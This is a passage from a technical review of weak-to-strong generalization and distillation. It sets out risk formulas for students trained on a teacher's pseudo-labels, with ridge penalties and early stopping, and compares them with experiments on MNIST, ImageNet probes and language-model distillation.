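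This kind of gain is impossible in two limiting cases. An infinitely wide teacher has no spill, so its student can improve the exponent only by reducing variance. The same is true if the pseudo-labels are unlimited and the penalty per pseudo-label vanishes. Only width then limits the student's capacity, so the student can't be both wider than the teacher and lower in capacity. It can still beat an overfitted teacher, but only by being narrower. For a = 2 and r = 1/2, if the overfitted teacher had a million true labels, the right width for the student would be on the order of 100 features.

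### Simulations with 20,000 directions

The theorem does not prove the faster rates, so Wu and colleagues tested them in simulations. They used Gaussian inputs and Gaussian linear features with 20,000 directions, and ran each experiment 25 times. For each teacher, they trained several students with different widths, penalties and numbers of pseudo-labels, and measured how both risks changed with n_T.

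When the teacher was overfitted, its risk stayed flat and a properly tuned student followed the minimax rate. Two of the three students had a better exponent than the teacher when the teacher was bias-dominated and the labels were clean, but none did when the teacher was optimally tuned. The measured risks closely matched the formula in all three settings, which is good evidence that the additive bound is looser than necessary.

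These features satisfy the assumption about sums of squares, so the simulations do not test the theory outside its conditions. The formula also fit well when Wu and colleagues checked it for nonlinear features, on both simulated data and the MNIST images of handwritten digits, but they did not check the exponents there.

### How this fits with the 2024 result

In 2024, Ildiz and colleagues found that even the best possible teacher does not improve the student's exponent. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ridge penalty, which the student in the 2024 paper lacked. The penalty explains part of the difference, but the two papers also compare the student with different models.

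Ildiz and colleagues compare the weakly supervised student with the same student trained on true labels, while Wu and colleagues compare it with its own teacher. These comparisons give opposite results for the student in the table above. Its risk falls faster than its teacher's, which does not fall at all, but only at the same rate as the risk in the last column, so by Ildiz and colleagues' 2024 standard, this student has not improved the exponent either.

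The training rule matters for both comparisons. The student of Ildiz and colleagues is a minimum-norm interpolator with more features than pseudo-labels, so its capacity K_S equals n_S. Because K_S/n_S is one, the student inherits the teacher's variance and spill at full order. It therefore couldn't improve on its teacher's exponent in the model of Wu and colleagues.

Conversely, the 2024 theorem does not carry over to a student with a ridge penalty. Its proof requires Ω to stay away from zero, which holds for an interpolator but not for a student whose capacity is far below its number of labels. With a = 2, r = 1/2, no label noise and a penalty of n_S^(−2/3), the risk of a student trained on true labels falls as n_S^(−2/3). By the risk formula, a teacher that exaggerates the target's coefficients optimally would improve this to n_S^(−1). But that teacher would have to know the target, and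 it would only be compensating for an excessive penalty, since without a penalty the student's risk would fall as n_S^(−2) on true labels.

The papers also treat label noise differently. Ildiz and colleagues let it shrink as the sample grows, while Wu and colleagues hold it constant and train the teacher with almost no penalty. Their teacher overfits the noise and its risk never falls, which is why a student can improve on it so much.

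## Choosing when to stop (October 2026)

A ridge penalty filters the teacher's errors however long the student trains, but a student with no penalty and unlimited pseudo-labels has to stop at the right time to filter them. Wu and colleagues left early stopping to future work because their formulas cover only ridge penalties. In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette presented formulas for the student's risk at every stopping time in the setting of Medvedev and colleagues, where a narrow teacher trains a much wider student. If the target is a single spherical harmonic, a student that stops at a suitable time has a risk of the order of the teacher's risk squared. For some targets with several components, no stopping time achieves this, because the same time has to suit every component.

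### The student's risk over time

As before, the teacher's effective ridge ν solves Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ν) = m_T, and its risk is L_T = Σ_i λ_i β_i² · ν/(λ_i + ν). On average, the teacher keeps a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + ν) of the target's coefficient in direction i, and by time t the student has copied a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of that. The average student's error gives the bias,

B(t) = Σ_i λ_i β_i² · [(ν + λ_i exp(−λ_i t))/(λ_i + ν)]².

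It falls during training to a floor set by the teacher's own shortfall.

The variance comes from the teacher's spill. Let q_i be the share of the spill that lies in direction i. It is proportional to λ_i/(λ_i + ν)², which is largest where λ_i equals ν, at the edge of the teacher's capacity. The variance is the total spill times the share of it that the student has copied:

V(t) = H(t) · Σ_i λ_i β_i² · λ_i ν/(λ_i + ν)², with H(t) = Σ_i q_i (1 − exp(−λ_i t))².

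H(t) rises from zero to one during training.

The variance was the harder term to derive. The teacher's risk depends on a random projection onto the functions that its units cannot represent, and it can be calculated from the average of this projection. The student's risk also contains the projection multiplied by itself, with the training filter in between, and the average of this product is not the product of the averages. Oliveira and Paquette find the missing term by adding a small multiple of the filter to the random matrix behind the projection, calculating how the solution of the fixed-point equation responds, and differentiating.

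For example, with a target of degree 2 in 32 dimensions, a teacher with 32³ = 32,768 units has a risk of 0.0017. Only 0.003% of the teacher's spill lies in degrees 0 to 2, while 43% lies in degree 4 and the rest in higher degrees. The table gives the formula's values for the student, in millionths.

| Training time | Bias | Variance | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 157,000 | 0.02 | 157,000 |
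| 1 million | 128 | 0.06 | 128 |
| 3.6 million | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 million | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 million | 2.8 | 71 | 74 |
| 1 billion | 2.8 | 686 | 688 |
| Convergence | 2.8 | 1,678 | 1,681 |

For a long period between the time scales for degree 2 (216,000) and degree 4 (264 million), the student has learned nearly all of the signal and hardly any of the spill. At time 3.6 million, its risk is about 560 times lower than the teacher's, and training almost three times as long raises the student's risk by only 30%.

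The paper describes the best stopping time as the point where bias and variance are equal. This is only a rough guide, because the sum of bias and variance need not be smallest where the two are equal. In this example they are equal near 17 million, where the student's risk is about twice its minimum.

### Squared risk for a single degree

The main theorem concerns a target that is one harmonic of degree k. The dimension d grows, and the teacher's width grows with it as m_T = d^α. If α is greater than k, then

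L_T is of order d^(−(α−k)), and L_S is of order d^(−2(α−k)),

where the student stops at time (log m_T + log(1/L_T))/λ, with λ the variance of the degree-k harmonics. If α is k or less, the teacher is too narrow to learn the target, and both risks stay of order one.

The case k = 2 and m_T = d³ shows where the powers come from. The sum Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ν) has to equal d³, and harmonics of degree 2 or less contribute little to it because there are only about d²/2 of them. The rest comes from higher degrees. Their total variance is of order 1/d, nearly all of it in directions with variance far below ν, so they contribute about 1/(dν). This makes ν of order d^(−4). Degree-2 harmonics have variance λ of order d^(−3), so the teacher's risk is about ν/λ, or 1/d.

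When training stops, the student's bias is about (ν/λ)², or 1/d². The student has also copied the teacher's spill in degrees up to 2, which is a share of order 1/d² of the total spill. The total spill is of order 1/d, so the variance is of order 1/d³. The student's risk is therefore of order 1/d².

This meets the general lower bound, so no stopping time can give a better order.

The theorem does not depend on the shape of the ReLU, but changing the activation function changes which degrees the network can represent. For example, a network with tanh units represents only odd degrees, and adding a generic bias term to sigmoid units lets a network represent every degree. The squared risk holds for any degree the network can represent, provided the network can also represent some degree above α. Every non-polynomial activation meets this condition.

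### From too early to too late

Oliveira and Paquette also work out what happens if the student stops at the wrong degree. The next table uses a target of degree 2 and a teacher with d⁵ units, whose risk is of order d^(−3).

| Last degree the student learns | Order of the student's risk | Gain over the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None, the student is worse |
| 2 | d^(−6) | Quadratic |
| 4 | d^(−5) | Smaller power |
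| 6 or higher | d^(−3) | None beyond a constant factor |

A student that stops after degree 1 has not yet learned the target, and a better teacher would not help it. After degree 4, it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 spill, a share of order 1/d² of the total. This adds d^(−5) to the risk, which outweighs the bias of d^(−6). By degree 6, the student has passed the limit of the teacher's capacity and copied a fixed share of the spill.

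In general, suppose the teacher can learn the target and the student stops after degree g:

- If g < k, the student's risk is of order one.
- If k ≤ g ≤ (α + k)/2, it is of order L_T², apart from a possible logarithmic factor at the upper end.
- If (α + k)/2 < g < α, it is of order d^(2g − 3α + k), which lies between L_T² and L_T.
- If g ≥ α, it is of order L_T.

For the teacher with d³ units, the third range contains no degree that a ReLU network can represent. The student still passes through intermediate gains between degrees 2 and 4, as it does at 100 million in the first table.

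### Why the earlier exponent was lower

The bound of Medvedev and colleagues applies to the same student, so it can be compared directly with the new formula. For the target of degree 2 and the teacher with d⁵ units, their bound guarantees a risk of order d^(−4), up to logarithms, if training stops after degree 2, while the new formula gives d^(−6). If training stops after degree 4, their bound guarantees no improvement. With d³ units, it guarantees no improvement at any stopping time, because it requires more than d^(2k) = d⁴ units.

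The bound is loose because it overestimates the share of the spill in low degrees. This share is of order d^(2k)/m_T² in the new formula, but the earlier proof only gives an upper bound of order d^(2k)/m_T, again up to logarithms. If the student stops right after learning the target, the earlier bound therefore gives at best L_S ≤ L_T^(5/3), and its exponent tends to 3/2 as the teacher gets wider. The exponent of 1.49 reflects the same limit.

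But the new result does not replace the earlier bound, because the earlier bound does not rely on an unproven approximation and holds in a fixed dimension, while the new exponents apply as the dimensions grow.

### Targets with several components

Choosing when to stop is harder when the target has harmonics of several degrees, because the student learns each degree at a different time. Early stopping still works if the teacher is wide enough to learn all of them, meaning α > K, where K is the highest degree in the target. A student that stops after learning degree g, for any K ≤ g < α, then has a smaller risk than its teacher by a power of d, whatever the target's coefficients are.

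The paper states that the improvement is at least a factor of d^(α−K) throughout this range. This bound is too optimistic for late stops and conflicts with the paper's own phases. For the degree-2 target and d⁵ units, it would imply a risk of d^(−6) when stopping after degree 4, but the phases imply d^(−5). By the paper's variance formula, the guaranteed factor is, up to logarithms, the smaller of d^(α−K) and d^(2(α−g)), which is still a power of d.

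If the student stops before it has learned every component, its risk is at least as large as the signal it has not learned. If it also stops before the edge of the teacher's capacity, all its other errors are negligible compared with the teacher's risk. The student's risk is then smaller than the teacher's by a power of d only if the unlearned signal is also smaller than the teacher's risk by a power of d.

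In two examples of what can go wrong, the target is mainly a degree-2 harmonic, with a small share of the signal in degree 4.

**A component beyond the teacher's capacity.** The teacher has d³ units, and degree 4 contains a share c/d of the signal. The teacher learns degree 2 well but keeps only a fraction of order 1/d of the degree-4 coefficient. Its risk is approximately

L_T = (0.07 + c)/d,

where 0.07/d comes from degree 2 and c/d is the missing degree-4 signal. A student that stops after degree 2 almost eliminates the first part. It can't reduce the second part at any stopping time, because the teacher's labels contain almost nothing of the degree-4 component. The best student's risk is therefore about c/d. If c = 1, this is only 7% below the teacher's risk. If c = 0.07, the student's risk is half the teacher's, but the ratio does not improve further as the dimension grows.

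The teacher's risk tends to zero in this example, so a small teacher risk alone does not guarantee a large gain. The teacher must also be able to learn every component, including those that contribute little to the target.

**Components that need different stopping times.** Now the teacher has d⁵ units, enough to learn both degrees, and degree 4 makes up a share B/d⁵ of the signal. The teacher's risk is of order d^(−3), nearly all of it from degree 2. With either component alone, the student could reach the square of the teacher's risk. For the mixture, that square would be d^(−6).

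A student that stops after degree 2 has not learned the degree-4 signal and has a risk of at least about B/d⁵. If it continues until it has learned that signal, it copies the teacher's degree-4 spill, which also adds an error of order d^(−5). Stopping in between helps only by a constant factor. If the student has learned a fraction s of the degree-4 coefficients, its risk is approximately

[B (1 − s)² + A s²]/d⁵,

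where A is a constant of about 0.000035. Oliveira and Paquette plot the case B = A, in which the best student learns exactly half of the degree-4 component. Its risk is then half of what it would be at either extreme. For any fixed B, the lowest risk is of order d^(−5), which is L_T^(5/3).

This conflict arises because gradient training from zero learns directions of equal variance at the same speed, so early stopping cannot separate them. The degree-4 signal lies in a single harmonic, while the spill is spread over about d⁴/24 harmonics with the same variance. A method that was given the signal's harmonic could keep it and drop the rest.

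### What the simulations test

For ReLU networks, all these results depend on Gaussian universality and on a deterministic equivalent whose ratio to the actual risk tends to one as the dimension grows. The claims about the best possible stopping time also require the approximation to hold at all stopping times at once.

Oliveira and Paquette tested the formulas on ReLU teachers with inputs and first-layer weights on the sphere. They used a degree-2 target and d³ units, with 32 random teachers each for d = 8 and d = 16, and 8 for d = 28. The simulated risks closely followed the predicted curves throughout training. The table gives the formula's values for these teachers and for students that stop at 4 log(d)/λ, the time marked in the paper's plots.

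| Dimension | Teacher's units | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | L_S / L_T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 0.0039 | 0.000022 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.0027 | 0.0000085 | 1.2 |
| 28 | 21,952 | 0.0019 | 0.0000037 | 1.1 |

The last column approaches one, so the student's risk is already close to the square of its teacher's in these dimensions. The teacher's 1/d scaling and the student's 1/d² scaling appear only in higher dimensions. From 8 to 28 dimensions, the teacher's risk falls by a factor of 2.1 and the student's by 6, rather than by 3.5 and 12. In such low dimensions, the degree-4 harmonics still have variances close to ν, and the teacher learns part of them.

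These tests do not show how wide the student has to be. The formulas assume an infinitely wide student, but a finite one has its own random first layer, which adds variance. Oliveira and Paquette expect the added variance to matter little once the student is wide enough relative to the teacher, but they have not calculated the required width.

In practice, one also has to choose the stopping time without knowing the target. If the target has a single degree, a rough guess at that degree is enough, because the student's risk stays low for a long time. The choice is harder for mixed targets. In the last example, the degree-4 part of the teacher's predictions contains about as much spill as signal, so its size alone is not enough to tell whether the student should learn it.

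### Logistic loss and learned features

Under squared error, a student that trains for too long returns to its teacher's risk. Training for too long can do more harm under logistic loss, the standard loss for classification, which equals log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for a prediction f(x) and a label y of −1 or 1. If the model has enough features to classify every training example correctly, larger weights always reduce this loss further, so the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

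Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study this case with true labels drawn at random from a logistic model. With a suitable stopping time, the expected logistic loss on new inputs approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, and the predicted probabilities become accurate. If training never stops, the expected loss diverges to infinity. The best stopping time is therefore finite, but it depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem applies to optimally tuned training and doesn't give a practical rule for when to stop. The setting also has no teacher, and a teacher's hard labels would violate the assumption that labels are random, because the same input always receives the same label.

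According to PulseAugur, a website that summarizes AI research, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Scott Geng, Dutch Hansen and Jerry Li, 2026) concludes that a student does not necessarily need more capacity than its teacher, for linear models under certain data distributions. This fits the results for ridge students that share their teacher's features. Those students gain from stronger shrinkage, not from a larger model.

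Early stopping can also help when the student learns its own features. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to each patch of an input. Some inputs contain an easy signal, some a hard one and some both. The teacher is linear and can only guess on inputs with just the hard signal, while the student is a ReLU network whose first layer is trained. When an input has both signals, the teacher can label it correctly from the easy one, so the student can learn the hard one from those labels. With abundant data, the student provably reaches nearly zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with a substantial share of the pseudo-labels. In experiments, its test error rose to about the teacher's level when training continued until it fitted all the pseudo-labels. With scarce data, even a student that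 fits every pseudo-label can generalize almost perfectly, provided the dataset is not too small.

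## Tests on real data and trained networks

Most of the simulations so far use inputs that satisfy the theory's assumptions or nearly do. Real data are a harder test, but only when the theory predicts a number to compare with the measurement. Wu and colleagues make such a comparison for random-feature networks on images of handwritten digits. Experiments with trained networks mostly show the expected curves or rankings, such as a student that outperforms its teacher and then gets worse, but more than one mechanism can produce the same pattern.

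### Predicted and measured error on handwritten digits

Wu and colleagues' formula for the student's risk requires the spectrum and the target's coefficients, which are unknown for real images. For the MNIST digits, they estimate both from a large dataset and then calculate the risk for different widths, penalties and sample sizes.

They compare these values with random-feature networks trained on the images. The activation function is erf, a smooth S-shaped curve. Teacher and student have the same width and the same number of labels, and the student's penalty is twice the teacher's. Two plots show the student's error against width, one for three penalties and the other for three sample sizes, with ten runs per setting. The average errors lie close to the predicted curves.

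This quantitative test goes beyond what the theorem guarantees, because features of real images need not satisfy its assumption about sums of squares. But it can't test the paper's main claim, that the student's exponent can be better than the teacher's. With equal widths, equal sample sizes and penalties that differ by a factor of two, the two capacities stay in roughly the same proportion as the networks grow, which rules out a better exponent under the paper's theorem. The experiment also provides no evidence about deep networks, since the first layers are still random.

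### Frozen features and fine-tuned ones

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained linear students on photographs, with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, as the teacher. The students were linear probes on the frozen features of two DINO networks, which had learned from images without labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

| Student's features | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Student, true labels | Gap recovered |
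|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat their teacher without changing their features, so fixed features are enough for weak-to-strong generalization on real data. The experiment doesn't show which mechanism was at work. Identifying it would require knowing how the signal and AlexNet's errors were spread over the principal directions of the DINO features.

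In another probing experiment, which bears more directly on the mechanism, Burns and colleagues trained probes as students on two kinds of artificial wrong labels. One kind came from flipping true labels at random, and the other from a classifier that used only some of the strong model's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The students largely ignored the random errors but imitated the classifier's. The linear calculations show the same contrast between independent noise and a teacher's errors, but the experiment tests only its direction, not its size.

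Language models showed similar trends with frozen features and with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning gave better results. On a selection of language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the strong model on the weak teacher's labels, froze it, and trained a probe on true labels. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. Training on flawed labels had therefore changed the features so that the true task was easier for a linear model.

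### Early stopping in language models

Burns and colleagues also tracked their students' accuracy during training. When predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, students much stronger than their teacher improved at first and then got worse, even within a single pass over the examples. As the linear theory would suggest, they were learning the teacher's mistakes as a pattern that carried over to new inputs, rather than memorizing examples they had seen before.

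The researchers used true labels to find the best time to stop training. Stopping then, rather than at the end of training, raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and about 15 points on the language-classification tasks. Stopping based on held-out teacher labels achieved only about a third of the 15-point gain, so these labels are a poor guide to when to stop, as they were in the linear models.

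The rise and fall in accuracy resembles the curves of Medvedev and colleagues, and of Oliveira and Paquette. In their models, however, the whole gain disappears at convergence, and the runs here ended long before convergence. Nobody calculated in advance when the accuracy should peak or how much it should drop, so the resemblance is only in the shape of the curves.

It is harder for the theory to explain why larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those mistakes. A linear model could still explain this if pretraining gave larger models a more favorable spectrum, with the task in strong directions and the weak teacher's mistakes in weak ones. The accuracy measurements can't show whether this is the reason.

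### Adding more teacher-labeled text

Experiments with language models also test what happens as pseudo-labels accumulate. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). As in the linear models, teacher and student trained on different parts of the dataset. The error is cross-entropy on real text, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

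Students larger than their teachers could outperform them, given enough training. In a separate comparison, Busbridge and colleagues varied the number of teacher-labeled tokens from 8 billion to 512 billion. They report that a student beats its teacher only when the number of tokens is limited. With enough tokens, the student's error rises again and eventually matches the teacher's.

The paper thus supports the claim of Zeinalpour and Najafi that more pseudo-labels eventually remove the gain. In their linear model, a student without a penalty beats its teacher only when the number of pseudo-labels is within a certain range. They regard the language-model result as the first evidence at this scale for the upper limit of that range. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the loss of the gain to closer imitation of the teacher, as in the linear case, but add that this doesn't explain why the student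 was ever better.

The agreement is again in shape only. Busbridge and colleagues give no formula for the number of tokens at which the gain peaks or disappears, and their fitted scaling law can't supply one. It predicts the student's cross-entropy as

student's cross-entropy = teacher's cross-entropy + a positive term,

and the positive term shrinks as tokens are added. The law therefore never predicts a student better than its teacher, or an error that rises with more tokens. Since it still fits the data to within about 1%, the gains it misses were probably small, on the order of 0.02 at a cross-entropy of 2.3.

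The experiment also does not show whether the student's early advantage came from limited data, early stopping or both, because training on more tokens means taking more training steps. In linear models, these are separate mechanisms with different formulas. One could tell them apart by holding the teacher-labeled text fixed and varying only the number of passes over it.

### Compared with training on true labels

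Busbridge and colleagues also compared their students with the same models trained directly on text. Students with a suitable teacher did better when the number of tokens was modest, but the models trained on text always did better given enough tokens.

The difference between noise and teacher errors would produce this pattern. The next token in a real text is a noisy label because it is only one of many plausible continuations, while the teacher provides probabilities for all of them. The teacher's advantage matters less as the amount of text grows.

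Larger students needed better teachers to benefit. In one set of runs, a student with 198 million parameters did better learning from any of the teachers tested than from the text itself. A student with 1.82 billion parameters did so only with teachers given the largest of four training budgets.

It also matters whether the student sees the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues trained some of the small students on only the token to which the teacher gave the highest probability. Increasing the data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens made these students' predicted probabilities less accurate, whereas more data made them more accurate when students trained on the full probabilities. This shows that a trained network can learn a systematic error in its labels more fully as the number of labels grows, but many of these teachers were larger than the student, so it is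 not evidence about weak teachers in particular.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Ildiz and colleagues, all three students beat their teachers, but none beat the same student network trained on true labels. Each student was a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. The three teachers were small networks with three convolutional layers each, and they had 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters. The researchers trained every model for 60 passes over the training images and tested it on the standard test set.

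Ildiz and colleagues attribute the failure to beat true labels to the features the teachers use. Nothing in the training of a small convolutional network makes it keep only the directions that its student can learn well, as the best subset teacher does. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment neither measures which directions the teachers use nor includes a teacher that selects the right ones. A simpler explanation is that nearly all CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so replacing them with a teacher's predictions removes little noise and mostly adds mistakes.

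The student's lead over its teachers is also hard to interpret. Teacher and student trained on the same images, while the theory assumes new ones for the student. A network is usually more accurate on images it has trained on than on new ones. If a teacher labeled 90% of its training images correctly but only 70% of the test images, for example, its student would learn from labels that were 90% correct, and part of the student's advantage on the test set could come from those better labels rather than from filtering out errors. The ResNet-50 was also pretrained, and fine-tuning could change its features, so the experiment does not isolate any of the linear mechanisms.

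### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

If a student filters its teacher's errors, the most accurate teacher need not be the best one. Large language models provide examples, though with teachers stronger than the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving a teacher beyond some point made its student worse, because the student found the teacher increasingly hard to match. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used a student with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the gain from each teacher at the best-performing mix of real text and teacher predictions. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one of the student's own size improved its accuracy on later tasks by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% for one with 8 billion.

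Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a criterion for choosing among weak teachers. Their student can be any linear learner with fixed settings, such as ridge regression or gradient training from zero with a fixed stopping time. Let T be the operation that turns a set of labels into the student's predictions, f* the target and e the teacher's error. Then

student's error = T e − (f* − T f*).

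The second part is what the student would lose even with true labels, and it is the same for every teacher. Teachers differ in T e, the error left after the student's training filters it. For a student with no penalty and unlimited pseudo-labels, T keeps exactly the part of a function that the student can represent, so the best single teacher is the one whose error has the smallest representable part, however large the rest is.

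The criterion also changes how to combine teachers. Suppose the student can represent the target and two teachers make uncorrelated errors. Teacher A has a risk of 0.10, all from errors the student can represent. Teacher B has a risk of 0.50, but only 0.02 comes from such errors.

| Source of the labels | Error of the labels | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Teacher B | 0.50 | 0.02 |
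| Most accurate mix (83% A, 17% B) | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| Best mix for the student (17% A, 83% B) | 0.35 | 0.017 |

The mix with the most accurate labels gives the student four times the risk of the best mix. Li and Cai prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large when the risk that would remain with true labels is excluded.

Applying the criterion requires some true labels. Li and Cai construct two possible targets that are compatible with the same teacher predictions and the same trained students, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. Training on one of the teachers raises the risk from 3.25 to 4.25 if the first target is correct, but lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 if the second is correct.

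A small number of true labels can be enough, though. With m candidate teachers and n true labels, the expected loss from choosing an imperfect mix is at most of order (m − 1)/n, regardless of how many features the student has. The factor m − 1 can shrink if the teachers' training rules are known, because their predictions then reveal part of the target. Li and Cai call the smaller factor the unresolved trace.

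Li and Cai tested this prediction numerically, but only on synthetic data. For unresolved traces of 2, 4 and 8, the theory predicts a loss of 2.16, 4.31 and 8.63 in units of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The simulations gave 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65. In another simulation, they ranked teachers by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when errors were structured. They leave open whether real teachers differ this much.

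Experiments on real networks suggest that the effect exists. According to Li and Cai, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that weak-to-strong gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other, and not only on the teacher's accuracy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calculates a score from the two models' internal features, without labels. The score predicted trends in student performance across 52 language models on five tasks. This is consistent with the result that unlabeled data are insufficient, because the score also relies on assumptions about how the two models' features relate to the task. However, the experiments tested only how well the score ranks students, not whether it predicts the value of a student's risk.
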